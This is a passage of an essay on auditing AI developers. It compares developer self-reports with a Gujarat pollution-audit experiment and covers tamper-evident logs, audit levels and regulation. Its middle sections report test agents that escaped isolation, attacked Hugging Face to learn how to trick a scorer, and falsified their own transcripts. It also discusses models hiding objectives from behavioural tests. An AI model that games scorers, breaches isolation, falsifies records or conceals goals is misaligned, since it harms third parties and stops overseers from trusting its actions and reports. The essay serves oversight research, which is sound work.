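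Both results make sense given how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. An accurate reading was therefore riskiest for the dirtiest plants, which made most of the cuts. The size of the average fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

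The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees alone would have achieved little, since an auditor whom nobody checks could keep the extra money. They also warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the arrangement lasted longer. The arrangement also didn't reduce missing reports, since roughly 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit in a given year.

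### The developer's account is a second self-report

An AI developer is in much the same position as a plant that hires its own auditor. It runs the agent, stores the execution record, decides who may see that record and often writes the only public summary. A bad finding could delay a release or cost the developer business, as honest emissions tests would have cost Volkswagen. The developer may still be honest, and it has legitimate reasons to keep some records private, such as protecting customers' data. But outsiders who can't see the record have to rely on the developer's word about what the agent did, just as the developer may have relied on the agent's own report.

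Outside evaluators have usually seen only part of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that developers rarely, if ever, gave evaluators access to training data, a model's internal activity or even basic documents about its training. Most evaluators had a few weeks or less and worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case.

### What investigators saw after the Hugging Face attack

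In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents. About 1,200 of them, which should have been working in isolation, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

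OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company over three visits and published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They relied on a copy of the agents' message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

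At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported gaps, it added a much larger set, selected by searching for any use of the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board, although missing pieces of transcripts reduced what they could see to a little over 90%. This was a good check because it tested whether OpenAI's selection was complete without relying on OpenAI's description of it.

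They couldn't check everything in this way:

| Question | What the investigators could check | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI remove anything from the transcripts? | They noticed no sign of it | They had OpenAI's attestation that it had not |
| Do the transcripts show what the agents really did? | They found falsified entries in at least 96 | Subtler falsification could have escaped them |
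| Is the copy of the message board intact? | They saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but never succeed | OpenAI made the copy a week after the period they studied |
| What was the main model involved? | They read its transcripts | They couldn't run it, and relied on OpenAI for its purpose |

The third row matters because some agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

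### The falsified transcripts

The 96 transcripts with falsified entries make up about 7% of the set. In every case the investigators found, an agent was trying out falsification on a small scale, and the result was easy to spot. They found no agent that used it to hide a large part of its work.

The count of 96 is a minimum. If the investigators' search found 80% of cases, the true number would be about 120, and if it found 50%, the true number would be 192. Nobody knows what share it found, and any cases it missed are likely to be the better hidden ones.

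The agents' motive resembles that of trial participants who threw pills away before a count. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to change what it would read. OpenAI doesn't seem to have set up such a check, but at least 20% of the agents in the set expressed a clear interest in tampering. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but a false entry also misleads human readers. Checking execution records may therefore encourage agents to falsify them, unless the agents can't alter the records.

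### An OpenAI model as the analyst

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and ran it with about $400,000 of free credit from the company. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model.

The investigators report that the model made errors they didn't catch for some time. They also report that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. They noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have detected any. They say the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

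A second check by another developer's model would have been useful, since that model would probably have made different errors. But OpenAI would have had to let confidential transcripts leave its systems or run a competitor's model inside them. It would have been easier to plant some events in the transcripts and count how many the analyst reported.

### Were the access terms too restrictive?

The case against the terms is that OpenAI had too much control over what outsiders could ask and publish. The company set the dates the inquiry covered and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. Other questions were out of scope, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from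 the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100.

Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators may soften or avoid findings that could end their relationship with a developer, because they depend on the developer's goodwill for access to future models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a similar pressure in a footnote to their full report. They write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction.

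In their defence, the authors accepted no payment apart from the free credit, and they stand by their conclusions. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where noted in the report. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had identified, and the published report is unflattering to the company. Their admission in the footnote is credible because it goes against their own interest, but readers can't tell what they would have written without that concern.

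The inquiry is strong evidence about what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, and much better evidence than OpenAI's account alone would have been. It provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI handled the incident well.

### What does a signature prove?

Cryptography can protect a record against later changes. A program computes a *hash* of the record, a short string of characters that changes if even one character of the record does. The record-keeper then signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. If each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, editing or deleting an entry in the middle creates a mismatch with the hash stored in the next entry.

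Suppose a developer sends the latest hash from its log to an outside body every hour. The hash doesn't reveal what is in the log. If investigators request the log six months later, they can recompute the hashes and compare them with the outside body's copies. A mismatch would show that someone had changed the log. Without those copies, a developer that controlled the secret key could rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

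A valid signature shows that a record hasn't changed since someone signed it, not that the record was true. A Gujarat auditor could have signed an invented reading as easily as a real one. Similarly, if an agent falsifies an entry before the system signs it, the false entry will still have a valid signature. To prevent this, the developer has to run the logging program where the agent can't interfere with it. Even then, the log will omit anything the program couldn't observe.

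Standard documents have a similar limit. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose that each AI system carry a machine-readable file describing its bias, energy use and sources of training data in a common format. They base this on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that US government buyers came to require from suppliers. A buyer can check the list without seeing the program's source code.

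A common format would make missing information obvious and save developers from writing a different report for every country. But the developer still fills in the file, so it is only an attestation until someone else repeats the measurements. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently on inputs that nobody had tested when the file was written. Signing the file would prove who issued it and that nobody had changed it since, which is useful if a claim later turns out to be false.

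### Can tests show that a model has no hidden objective?

Even a complete and accurate record of a test shows only how the model behaved during the test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this falls short of what laws and official guidelines increasingly expect, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective in every test produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective.

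A simple calculation shows when the argument holds. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the tests:

| How often the tests expose a hidden objective | Chance of a hidden objective after a pass |
|---|---|
| Never | 5% |
| 40% of the time | about 3% |
| 90% of the time | about 0.5% |

Behavioural tests have some value for this purpose unless the model conceals its objective perfectly. But the developer can't tell from a pass which row applies, and tests on models trained to hide objectives can give only a rough estimate.

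Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower claims, such as showing that a model has a particular ability or measuring its bias. For hidden properties, they want developers to add evidence from inside the model by probing its internal activity, disabling parts of it to see whether its behaviour changes, and comparing the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat each analysis in a secure computing environment that kept the model's parameters secret, and would publish the result even if the analysis failed.

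They themselves raise the strongest objection, that internal evidence could be just as misleading. A developer might train a model to satisfy the probe without making the model safer. False alarms are also a problem when deception is rare. They cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 100 were deceptive, about half of the flags would be false alarms.

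Seth and Sankarapu reply that three kinds of evidence are harder to fool than one, and that if outsiders can't reproduce the results, governments should ask developers to prove less. That seems right, since developers who are legally required to supply impossible proof will probably submit a declaration instead. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and some of the disabling experiments practical today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they don't yet consider the full set of methods practical on the largest models.

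### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four levels of audit, so that readers know how much an audit relies on the company's word.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and limited private information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
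| 2 | Months; some internal access, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

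Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if investment began soon. So for now, audits are best at finding carelessness, and auditors don't yet have the tools to rule out deliberate deception.

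The Hugging Face inquiry doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. It lasted only six days, which is too short for level 1, but its access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts resembles level 2. The investigators mostly had to rely on OpenAI for anything the transcripts didn't cover.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may approve whatever it does. They list other sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence about which works. Level 3 would still require payment from someone other than the company.

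The Gujarat experiment is some of the best evidence we have, and it supports combining a central fund with random assignment and repeat checks. But parts of it would be hard to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised AI safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people in total. If only two organisations can test a model for a particular danger, assigning one at random achieves little. Gujarat's auditors also measured pollutants against numerical limits, while AI auditors often disagree about what to measure.

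Repeat checks would transfer more easily to AI audits. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model and publish how often the results matched. This wouldn't work for incidents. An engineering college could return to a factory ten days later and expect similar pollution, but nobody can observe an agent's past actions again, so the outside body needs protected logs from the start.

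### What current rules and pledges leave to declaration

EU law combines developers' declarations with a power to inspect. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to inspect every model, so it usually depends on what the developer submits.

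An EU code of practice goes further and asks for independent outside evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January. The requirement also depends on whether a company can find qualified evaluators, so the shortage of evaluators matters legally.

California relies more heavily on disclosure. Seth and Sankarapu compare SB 53, enacted in 2025, with SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. SB 1047 would have required a third party to assess safety. SB 53 still covers catastrophic risks, but it relies on companies to publish information and report incidents quickly.

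In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company can hire a lenient auditor, or none, without breaking the law.

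Two of those companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to do this and committed Anthropic to it whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators inside a company could see records as events unfold, rather than waiting to be invited in after an incident. Their value will depend on who selects and pays them, which records they can open without asking, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. Gujarat's auditors also had access to the plants, but those hired by the plants still reported false readings.
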